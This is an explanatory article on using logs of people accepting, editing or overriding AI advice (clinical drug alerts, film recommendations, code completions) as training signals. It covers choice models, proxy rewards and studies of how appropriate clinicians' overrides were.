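# Learning from human accept and override decisions in advisory AI systems

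## Advisory systems and the record their users leave

An advisory AI system recommends an action, and a person makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to warn prescribers about dangerous drug combinations, streaming services use them to suggest films, and software companies use them to suggest the next lines of code. These systems usually log what people did with the advice, and developers can train the next version on that log. It is not obvious whether this improves the advice, partly because few of these logs were designed for training.

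When a doctor prescribes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, to a patient who already takes amlodipine for high blood pressure, an alert can interrupt the order because the two drugs interact. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) sampled 496 overridden alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, and this pair was the most frequent. Doctors who got an alert of this grade could cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, they picked a reason from a short list, such as "will monitor as recommended", "will adjust dose as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". An override could therefore mean that the doctor kept both drugs but changed a dose, or prescribed exactly as planned.

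A film recommendation requires much less of the user. A Netflix member sees a title on the homepage and either plays it or scrolls on. A programmer using a code completion tool sees a suggested continuation at the cursor and either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. The stakes differ greatly, but in each case a system proposes something, a person responds, and software can record the response.

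### Accept, modify, reject, ignore

A user can accept a recommendation by doing what the system recommended, modify it by doing something close, reject it by doing something else, or ignore it by not responding. Rejecting the advice or modifying it before acting is an override. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed recommendations that people accept. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, call their version the take-rate, the fraction of recommendations offered that lead to a play.

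Real logs don't fit these definitions neatly, especially when users ignore advice. CDS Hooks, a standard published by the health data standards body HL7, lets a hospital's record software call outside advisory services and report back how the clinician responded. Advice that the clinician never touches produces no report, partly because the clinician may still return to it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code completion model on live use, describes a plugin that does the opposite, reporting a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds. Netflix records which titles it showed that nobody played, but a typical member looks over only 10 to 20 titles before losing interest, perhaps three of them in detail, so an unplayed title may be one that nobody considered. Because ignored advice can be missing from one log and counted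 as a rejection in another, acceptance rates from two products are not comparable until someone has checked which rule each product used.

Logs also misclassify cases where users modify a recommendation. If a doctor keeps both drugs but adjusts the dose as the alert recommended, the hospital log records an override. A programmer who takes a suggestion and then rewrites most of it is logged as having accepted it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) measures this for one coding tool. Users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but the figure fell to 49.1% after excluding those they then deleted or edited by half or more. These exclusions made up about a quarter of the logged acceptances.

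### What a complete record would hold

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out what a clinical system should record for each decision: the patient's state, the advice, the response, the action the clinician took, the clinician's identity, the payment contract that applied, and the outcome weeks or months later. With the time added and the contract left out, a full record for any advisory system has seven fields (case, advice, response, action, person, time and outcome), but hardly any real log contains them all.

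Clinical logs record the 	person and the case well, but they are a poor record of what happened next. The file that Slight and colleagues downloaded identified the patient, both drugs, the date, the practice, the prescriber and the stated reason, but the researchers had to read the charts to learn what the prescribers then did. Among 121 overrides that they judged appropriate and whose stated reason was "will monitor as recommended", the monitoring took place in 35.5%, so a stated intention is a poor substitute for the action field. Some hospitals store even less. The emergency department database used in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* held neither the reason for an override nor its outcome, so researchers could not use it to judge whether the alert or the doctor had been right.

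Film logs don't reliably identify the viewer. Netflix personalises by profile, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that a large percentage of profiles are shared by several members of a household, so a log can attribute a child's viewing of a cartoon to a parent. The logs also mostly lack the outcome, meaning whether the viewer was glad to have watched. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, note that a member may take weeks to finish a show and may never rate it. Researchers outside the companies often lack the advice field too. According to Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, in *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems*, past work relied on what users interacted with and only occasionally on what had been on their screens. Without that field, researchers can't distinguish a film that the viewer passed over from one that never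 appeared on the viewer's screen.

Coding tools keep the richest record of the user's action, because the accepted text stays in a file that the software can check again. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that GitHub's assistant Copilot collected: an opportunity to suggest, a suggestion shown, a suggestion accepted, and whether the text survived unchanged or mostly unchanged after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. The list stops at ten minutes and has no event for whether the code works. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) reports that programmers often check a suggestion only after accepting it, so the recorded time of acceptance is often not when they decided to keep it. Timing is more useful for some rejections. In the pilot studies behind *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were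 consistently blind dismissals, so they are evidence about the interruption and hardly any about the code.

### Policy, reward and proxy

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to recommend, and is usually a trained model. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward, which developers in this field compute from people's decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which describes Tab, the completion feature of the code editor Cursor. An accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion gets an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The policy therefore maximizes its average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

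That formula does not include correctness. Acceptance is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one the developer wants, and how well it works depends on what the developer wants. The evidence from coding is lukewarm. When Ziegler and colleagues matched Copilot users' logs to their survey answers, the acceptance rate tracked how productive users felt better than any other measure did, including the survival of the code, but the correlation was only 0.24. Feeling productive is also not the same as writing correct programs. GitHub later reported in *The road to better completions* that heavy emphasis on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, and it made the number of characters that users accept and keep an additional target for Copilot.

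Developers train on proxies instead of the real goal mostly because the real goal takes longer to measure. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impatient Bandits* that a recommender's full reward may take several weeks to arrive, and a developer who waits for it learns slowly. Proxies are available immediately but reflect the long-term goal imperfectly. Pan and colleagues describe building a reward for Netflix from plays, completions and thumbs-up ratings, and predicting the signals that have not arrived yet.

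### How these decisions differ from paid annotation

Paid annotators are the better-known source of human judgement in AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they typically compare two answers from a model and mark the better one, and developers train on those marks. Users' decisions to accept or override advice resemble these marks closely enough that the same mathematics can handle both. For example, a doctor who receives recommendation A but does B appears to have ranked B above A.

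The decisions come in far greater numbers, and nobody has to pay for each one. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, though it shows a suggestion for only some of them. Singh and colleagues estimate, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that 50 clinicians managing chronic illness would produce 500,000 to 750,000 logged decisions in six months, which they compare to a large RLHF annotation campaign. Someone still has to build the logging, however, and Singh and colleagues warn that even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation is intolerable in a busy clinic.

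The person deciding also has a stake in the result, which is a reason to take the decision seriously. A doctor who follows bad advice may harm a patient, and a programmer who accepts broken code has to fix it, whereas an annotator who prefers the worse of two answers just goes on to the next pair. Many users of advisory systems are also experts, and when they reject the advice, they often supply an alternative that the system did not offer and that they believe is better.

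Users of advisory systems make decisions to get their work done, whereas an annotator's whole task is to judge. An employer can give the same pair to five annotators and measure how often they agree, but no hospital has five doctors answer the same alert for the same patient at the same moment. Prescribers also have no duty to explain their decisions to the software. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, found no reason selected for 37.7% of overridden alerts. Staff typed their own reason in 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were gibberish such as "CCCC". Someone who types "CCCC" when asked for a clinical reason is trying to get past the prompt, so a developer who trains on such entries as considered judgements has misread what the person was doing.

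### From failure count to training signal

For a long time, researchers counted overrides of clinical alerts mainly as failures. The high published override rates encouraged this view. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a range of 49% to 96% and treat it as a reason to doubt that the alerts work. Researchers built models to predict overrides so that hospitals could suppress the alerts behind them, or reviewed past overrides to see which had been justified. Singh and colleagues read this literature as using overrides only to evaluate alert systems, never to train them.

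Recommender systems developed differently because their business changed. When Netflix mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. Streaming let the company log what members played, when, on which device and how far they got, and predicted star ratings became less central. Netflix does not seem to have treated an unplayed title as a failure of the service.

The shift in medicine came later and haltingly, and the history of the CDS Hooks standard shows how little demand there was at first. In *Hook-response*, a thread on the standard's developer forum, Cardon (2019) asked how a hospital's software could report to an advisory service that a clinician had used its suggestion. Another participant, Dennis Patterson, replied that the maintainers had removed a channel for this in 2018 because, as he had heard, no services were using it. A later version from HL7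 restored the channel as "feedback" and let services propose reasons for clinicians to choose from when they decline advice. The standard now describes acceptances and rejections as valuable information for improving a service.

Singh and colleagues go further and call overrides the most valuable data a clinical system produces. Their framework grew out of a single live deployment, and they have yet to report tests of its predictions, so it remains a fairly ambitious proposal. The older view was also partly right. Expert reviewers judged about a third of the overrides in the Harvard sample inappropriate, and a system that learned from all of them equally would have learned some dangerous prescribing.

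### The loop

Put together, the parts form a cycle:

1. The policy selects a recommendation, and the software displays it.
2. A person accepts, modifies, rejects or ignores it.
3. The software logs the decision, with whichever of the seven fields it happens to capture.
4. Developers convert the logged decisions into rewards and update the policy.
5. People meet the changed advice and adjust how they respond to it, and their new habits shape the next round of decisions.

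The length of the cycle varies widely. Cursor's developers need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports new versions of Composer, the company's coding agent, as often as every five hours. Singh and colleagues propose monthly updates for their clinical reward model because patients' outcomes take 30 to 90 days to appear.

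Developers have the least control over the step in which users' habits change. In a study of 112 primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting a reminder. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. This decline in response as alerts become more numerous and repetitive is called alert fatigue. The finding mostly compares clinicians who received many reminders with clinicians who received few. When the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders over time, they saw no steady decline in acceptance, so familiarity may matter less than volume.

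An updated policy also changes which decisions people get to make. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe "a strong positive feedback loop" at Netflix, in which the system recommends a popular video to more members, more of them watch it, and the extra viewing leads the system to recommend it more. Most of the company's statistical models in 2015 did not account for this loop.

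## What one acceptance or override reveals about the advice

Before training on a log of decisions, a developer has to work out what a single entry implies about the advice. Developers usually treat each entry as a comparison, like an annotator's preference label. The comparison can only be probabilistic, because people sometimes misjudge the advice or don't judge it at all.

### The logistic choice model

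Let A be the value of following the advice in a given case, and B the value of what the person would otherwise do. The standard model sets the probability of acceptance at

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A − B)))

where β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. If A and B are equal, the person accepts half the time. If the advice is better by one unit, someone with β = 3 accepts it 95% of the time, and someone with β = 0.25 only 56% of the time. RLHF relies on the same curve, under the name of the Bradley-Terry model, to explain which of two answers an annotator prefers.

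Developers use the formula in reverse, to infer A − B from people's decisions. Suppose a developer knows only that the advice is either one unit better or one unit worse than the alternative. An acceptance favours "better" by 20 to 1 if it comes from the person with β = 3, but by only about 1.3 to 1 if it comes from the person with β = 0.25. Singh and colleagues therefore let β rise with a clinician's estimated capability, so skilled clinicians' decisions count more in training.

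The formula handles careless acceptance badly. At β = 0 the person accepts half of all advice, whatever its quality, so no low value of β describes someone who accepts nearly everything unread. In the formula that person looks like a reliable judge who keeps receiving excellent advice. In an example from Singh and colleagues, three clinicians receive the same advice to start a heart failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines favour the drug but has never started a patient on it, so she refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third clinician accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count favours the drug two to one, but only the internist's decision is good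 evidence about it.

### Reading an action as a choice from a set

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the logistic model to many other kinds of human action. The paper is about robots, but its method also applies to advice. To interpret an action, a developer specifies the options the person was choosing from and what each would have led to. The probability of choosing an option is then exp(β × its value), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. With two options, this reduces to the logistic curve. The developer then uses Bayes' rule to give more credence to hypotheses about the person's values that made the observed choice likely.

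The example of a person switching off a robot shows why the set of available options matters. The person could have done nothing and let the robot carry on. Pressing the switch is therefore a choice of "stop here" over "continue as planned", and the robot can learn from it as it would from any other comparison.

The weak point is that the developer has to guess the set of options, because nobody observes it. If an alert window offers only "cancel the order" and "override", a doctor who wants a lower dose has to override. A developer who assumes that the window also offered a lower dose will conclude that the doctor preferred the full dose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the same mistake with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that assumes she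 saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues then simulated several kinds of wrong guess about a person's options in small grid worlds. The median loss in performance was zero for every kind, so many wrong guesses did no damage. The worst losses came when the robot assumed the person had an excellent option that they lacked and also left out some options they did have. In the extreme case, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. An advisory system risks something similar whenever its developer counts a suggestion the user never saw as one they considered and rejected.

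### A model with unexamined acceptance

A simpler model allows for people who accept advice without checking it. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question and the adviser errs with probability e. People accept a share r of the advice unchecked and check the rest. A person who checks reaches the wrong answer with probability h, independently of whether the adviser was wrong. People then accept correct advice with probability r + (1 − r)(1 − h) and wrong advice with probability r + (1 − r)h. The ratio of the first probability to the second measures how strongly an acceptance indicates that the advice was correct.

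For an override, the ratio is (1 − r)(1 − h) to (1 − r)h. The factor 1 − r cancels because in this model only people who checked override. The table uses h = 0.05 throughout, and its last two columns also assume e = 0.1.

| r | An acceptance favours "correct" by | An override favours "wrong" by | Share of advice overridden | Share of accepted advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 14% | 0.6% |
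| 0.5 | 1.86 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 7% | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 0.7% | 9.6% |

At r = 0.95, an acceptance is very weak evidence about the advice. About 64 independent acceptances of the same advice would provide as much evidence as one acceptance by a person who certainly checked it. Each override is as informative as before, but overrides fall from 14 in every 100 decisions to fewer than one. A reward that counts every acceptance equally, such as the 0.75 in the Cursor example, does not adjust for r.

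The 19 to 1 ratio measures the strength of the evidence, while the final odds that the advice was wrong also depend on e. With an adviser that errs in 10% of cases, about 32% of overrides reject correct advice. If the adviser errs as often as the people who check it (e = h), half of all overrides are mistaken, and if it errs less often than they do, most are. So as an adviser improves, a developer has less reason to assume that a single override means the advice was wrong, even if users check as carefully as before.

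### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that the checker's errors are independent is probably the least realistic. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates. Their choices showed little bias without AI suggestions, but when the suggestions were severely biased, they followed the AI's picks around 90% of the time. A developer who measured these people's error rate without the advice would have badly underestimated h. If people follow wrong advice 90% of the time, an acceptance favours "correct" by only 1.11 to 1 even if they always follow correct advice.

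The model also assumes that people skip the check equally often for good and bad advice. This assumption can be wrong in a way that helps the developer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) studied staff at a child maltreatment hotline who saw an algorithm's risk score for each case. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. If something about bad advice prompts people to check more often, an acceptance is stronger evidence that the advice was good than the average value of r would suggest.

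Finally, the model assumes that people never override advice without examining it. That is reasonable for a tool whose advice takes effect unless someone objects, but with many drug alerts, dismissing the advice is the quickest way to carry on. In the two Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, doctors overrode 95.2% of about 4.4 million alerts. This doesn't prove that they left the alerts unread, because most of the alerts may have been unhelpful. But if doctors dismissed nine alerts in ten unread and checked the rest, an override would favour "wrong" by only 1.10 to 1, while an acceptance would favour "correct" by the full 19 to 1. When people give the common response out of habit, the rarer one is more informative. Developers therefore need to know which response takes less effort in their product before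 they decide which to trust.

### When correcting takes more work than accepting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort directly. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from ten tables in company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a value described as the AI's reading of it, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

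The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to correct any value they flagged as wrong, while others only had to flag it. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

Participants who had to type the right value flagged fewer values. They missed more errors but flagged fewer correct values, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent.

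This result doesn't quite fit a simple rise in r. If the extra typing had made people blindly accept a random share of values, accuracy should have dropped, because more than half of the scored values were wrong. One explanation is that participants mostly held back the objections they were least sure of. Some of those objections would have been right, so the log would be missing real corrections. The objections that were recorded may be more trustworthy, but a developer can't assume that a user who didn't object to a value saw nothing wrong with it.

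The experiment also shows how far h can vary from case to case. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%. They therefore accepted 69% of these wrong values, so for such errors an acceptance could favour "correct" by at most 1.45 to 1. In one table, a correct value looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Most participants overrode good advice there, so a developer who went by the majority would have learned the wrong answer.

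Attitudes to AI, which 1,230 participants had reported in a survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than demographics did. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also flagged more correct values. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three values made a meaningful difference. Response time was little help in telling right decisions from wrong ones, because participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen in both cases.

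Beck and colleagues studied crowdworkers on a short task with little at stake, and had no comparison group that worked without suggestions. Doctors may well behave differently. Still, if people vary this much on a question with an objective answer, using a single r and h for all users will misstate the evidence from most individual decisions. An average r of 0.5 could mean that everyone checks half the time, or that half the users check everything and the other half check nothing. In the second case, a developer who can tell the two groups apart can treat each acceptance from the users who check as 19-to-1 evidence that the advice was correct.

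### Five causes of override

Even a careful override doesn't necessarily mean the advice was wrong. Singh and colleagues distinguish five causes of overrides and assign each to a different part of the system.

| Cause | Example from Singh and colleagues | What the override should update |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The patient has told the doctor about skipping a medicine, and the chart doesn't mention it | The system's description of the patient, which needs more information |
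| Judgement | An experienced internist with the same information rejects the drug because of high potassium | The reward model, the part that estimates how good each action is |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees but has no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing; developers should leave it out of the preference data |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval first | The system's description of the organisation and its rules |
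| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers to avoid the risk | The estimate of that clinician's skill, and possibly the support the system offers |

Only the second cause is a direct objection to the recommendation. Treating the other four as objections too can do harm. If many clinicians override a sound recommendation because they lack the skill to carry it out, the system may learn to stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

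Comments from prescribers suggest that most of these causes do occur, though not always in a pure form. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,243 alerts that urged primary care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them and postponed another 14.6%. One doctor wrote "home BP excellent", which is private information if the readings weren't in the record. Another argued that the patient was elderly and within an acceptable range, which is a matter of judgement. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, and one complained, "Never met him yet." Others wrote "Not PCP", meaning that the patient was another doctor's responsibility. No doctor admits to a lack of skill in the paper's representative comments, but that is perhaps the cause clinicians are least likely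 to write down.

Some doctors in the same study overrode alerts they agreed with, leaving comments such as "already discussed" and "done". These overrides don't clearly fit any of the five causes, though workflow comes closest, since it covers agreement without immediate action. Accepting an alert placed the recommended order in a cart, but doctors went on to sign only about a third of such orders. Even so, doctors who received the alerts ordered what the guidelines recommended more often than doctors who didn't (49.9% against 34.6%). Part of the difference came from orders placed outside the alert, so a log of clicks inside it would have missed much of the alert's influence.

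Clinicians don't label their overrides by cause, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the cause from four kinds of evidence. The first is what the clinician did instead. A different drug from the same class points to private information or judgement, while a wholly different course, such as a referral, points to protocol or capability. The second is the clinician's history, because someone who overrides everything in one area of medicine may lack confidence there. The third is a comparison with colleagues. If 85% of highly capable clinicians accept what this one rejects, capability becomes the more likely explanation. The fourth is the clinician's stated reason, if there is one.

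Stated reasons are the most direct evidence but often the least informative. In the Saudi data, the most common choice from the menu was "physician approved override", at 43.3% of overrides, which only repeats that an override took place. In about 81% of entries, doctors either chose this option or selected no reason, leaving the cause unrecorded.

Singh and colleagues accept that many overrides will have mixed or uncertain causes, so they want the system to assign each override a probability for each possible cause. This is circular because the system needs estimates of the clinician's skill and the advice's quality to judge whether an override reflects a lack of skill, and both estimates depend on how it classified earlier overrides. They suggest starting from hand-labelled examples and updating the classifier slowly, but they haven't shown that the estimates settle on the right values.

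### Rejection, edit and silence

Rejecting one answer to a yes-or-no question amounts to giving the other, but most advice involves more than two options. If a doctor rejects one of ten possible drugs and the log stores only the rejection, the doctor may have preferred any of the other nine or no drug at all. A rejection is much more useful when the log also stores what the person did instead, because the developer then knows which of two specific actions the person preferred.

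An edit usually carries even more information. It shows that the person preferred the new version, that the original was close enough to be worth fixing, and which part needed to change. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) draws three training signals from each edit of a text: a preference for the edited version over the original, an example of a good answer, and a penalty equal to the amount of editing.

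People often stop editing before the text is right, so an edit is good evidence that the changed part was wrong but much weaker evidence that the rest was right. Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model playing users who each had a list of hidden style preferences. Some users corrected a summary on every point, and others on only a random few. When the users had fixed everything, training on the edited summaries as examples of good answers reduced the editing needed later from 0.95 to 0.54, measured relative to the length of the summary. When they had fixed only some points, it fell only to 0.93.

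Jeon and colleagues add that the type of response is itself a choice. A programmer who deletes a suggestion could have edited it, so the deletion suggests that it was too far off to be worth repairing. But the programmer may also have been in a hurry, so the inference depends on how well the system's developer estimates the time and effort each response takes.

Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because it is often unclear whether the person saw the advice. Misra and colleagues treat an unedited text as an edit of size zero, and so as a success. *Eliminating Search Intent Bias in Learning to Rank* (2020) explains that most models of search-engine clicks assume that a user clicks on a result only if the user has examined it and it is relevant. A missing click can mean that either condition failed. With the same 5% error rate as before, silence favours "wrong" by 19 to 1 if the user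 examines every suggestion, but by only 1.10 to 1 if the user examines one in ten.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone looked. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) treats the programmer's state of mind as a hidden variable, because Copilot's logs don't show whether the programmer was reading the suggestion, thinking about other code or consulting documentation. *Reading Between the Lines* recovered some of this information by having 21 programmers watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they were doing at each moment. After accepting a suggestion they meant to check later, programmers next checked a suggestion in 54% of cases. A developer who estimates r from the keystroke alone will therefore set it too high.

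## What studies of overridden clinical alerts show

Researchers have studied overridden drug alerts since at least 2000. In many of these studies, reviewers read the patients' charts and judged whether the doctor had been right to override the alert. These judgments provide a rough test of whether an override means the advice was bad.

### Override rates by alert type

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The lowest rate comes from a teaching hospital between 2009 and 2012. It is an average across six kinds of alert, some of which only suggested a substitute from the hospital's list of preferred drugs. Doctors at the same hospital overrode 81.9% of allergy alerts. The highest rate comes from two months at an academic medical centre in late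 2013 and covers alerts about doses, duplicate drugs and interactions. Ancker and colleagues cite an older range of 49% to 96%, which van der Sijs and colleagues published in 2006.

The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the studies that Poly and colleagues list. A few of these ranges differ from those in the review's abstract.

| Alert type | Share overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
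|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Preferred-drug list | 61–85% | 57–83% |

Override rates also vary by setting. In one study in the review, emergency doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts, while doctors on general wards overrode 57%. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards instead of relying on logs, and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts. There is little sign that override rates have fallen over time. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) cite a rise in allergy overrides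 from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013 at two large medical centres. For interaction alerts, Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) still put the override rate above 90% in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers usually work from written criteria. A group of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses draws these up for each alert type, based on guidelines and earlier studies. Two reviewers then apply them to each chart separately, and a third settles any disagreement they can't resolve. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), an override of an allergy alert was inappropriate if the patient had the recorded allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and the patient was not being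 desensitised to it.

An override can be appropriate even when the alert was right, since the doctor may have kept both drugs and ordered the blood test that the alert recommended. The share of appropriate overrides is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often the overridden alerts were wrong.

Studies measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If reviewers agree on a share *a* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). In the "Inaccurate warning" study, the two reviewers agreed 94% of the time. About 66% of the overrides were appropriate, so the reviewers would agree by chance in 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%, of cases. These figures give the reported kappa of 0.87.

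Most published kappas are about this high, but some fail the same check. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) also reports a kappa of 0.87, with 88% agreement. In the study, 88.8% of overrides were judged appropriate. At that rate, reviewers would agree about 80% of the time by chance, so 88% agreement on a yes-or-no verdict should give a kappa of only about 0.4. The kappa and the agreement figure probably don't describe the same set of judgements.

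### How often doctors were right to override

At the teaching hospital studied from 2009 to 2012, a physician and a pharmacist judged that 98.0% of duplicate-drug overrides, 96.5% of allergy overrides and 62.0% of interaction overrides were appropriate. A developer who treated every override there as proof of a bad alert would mislabel at least 3.5% of the allergy overrides and at least 38% of the interaction overrides.

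A developer can't reliably tell from a high override rate which of these situations they are in. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them, and reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, but 87.5% of the reviewed overrides were appropriate.

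Overrides that appear safe for one type of alert in some hospitals may not be safe in others. Allergy overrides appear safe in the review, but *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that allergy alerts were among those that doctors most commonly overrode inappropriately in two Saudi hospitals.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers choose and judge their cases. The 0% for interaction alerts in the table comes from 15 overrides in the “Inaccurate warning” study. The study counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk of harm, however rare, so hardly any override of a genuine interaction could count as appropriate. Slight and colleagues drew their Harvard sample, in which 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate, from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates.

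An alert type can also be too broad a category for judging overrides. Wong and colleagues reviewed 1,418 overridden warnings about high doses in intensive care. Of the 429 that concerned continuous infusions, doctors had overridden 426 appropriately, and doses that followed the hospital's own guidelines had triggered many of these alerts. For the antibiotic ceftazidime, however, 25 of 45 overrides were inappropriate.

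### What happened with accepted alerts

Most of these studies reviewed only overridden alerts, which isn't enough to tell whether an override is informative. If 90% of overridden alerts are irrelevant, but so are 90% of accepted ones, you can't tell from the doctor's response whether an alert was relevant. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as not overridden in a Seoul emergency department.

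The logged responses were almost useless as evidence of whether an alert was clinically relevant. Of the overridden alerts, 7.0% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of the others. Much of the problem was how the log recorded acceptances. Doctors often removed the order that had triggered an alert and later placed the same order again, which the log counted as an acceptance. Park and colleagues counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, which raised the total to 355 of the 382 alerts. At least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances were therefore actually overrides.

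The corrected responses are much more informative. Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts and 340 of the 348 irrelevant alerts for which reviewers could judge the response. An override was therefore only about 1.8 times as likely for an irrelevant alert as for a relevant one, while a genuine acceptance was about 20 times as likely for a relevant alert as for an irrelevant one. This pattern is to be expected where doctors routinely dismiss alerts and rarely act on them.

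The exact ratios deserve little weight. They rest on 21 genuine acceptances, from a sample covering 20 alerts chosen because doctors often overrode them. The reviewers also agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.47 for relevance and 0.28 for the doctor's response. But the re-ordering problem is large enough that any developer using such a log should check for it first.

### Harm after overrides

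Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides. The most detailed figures come from intensive care, where researchers counted 16.5 definite and potential adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was proportionally larger for interactions (11.4 against 2.0) than for doses (17.6 against 11.1). Inappropriate overrides were also associated with intensive care stays 2.25 days longer. These associations may not be causal, because sicker patients may both receive riskier prescriptions and suffer more events.

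Wong and colleagues' study of high doses reports 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, but this difference is weaker evidence than it appears. The rates count only overrides after which the patient received the drug, and the inappropriate group had just 20 of these, with one event. If the study's 11 events had fallen at random among all the patients who received the drug, the chance of at least one in that group would still have been about 24%. Across all overrides, the rate was slightly lower in the inappropriate group, at about 0.6 per 100 compared with 0.8 in the appropriate group.

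The patient received the drug after only 20 of the 159 inappropriate overrides, perhaps because pharmacists and nurses caught many of the rest. An inappropriate override therefore does not always affect the patient's outcome.

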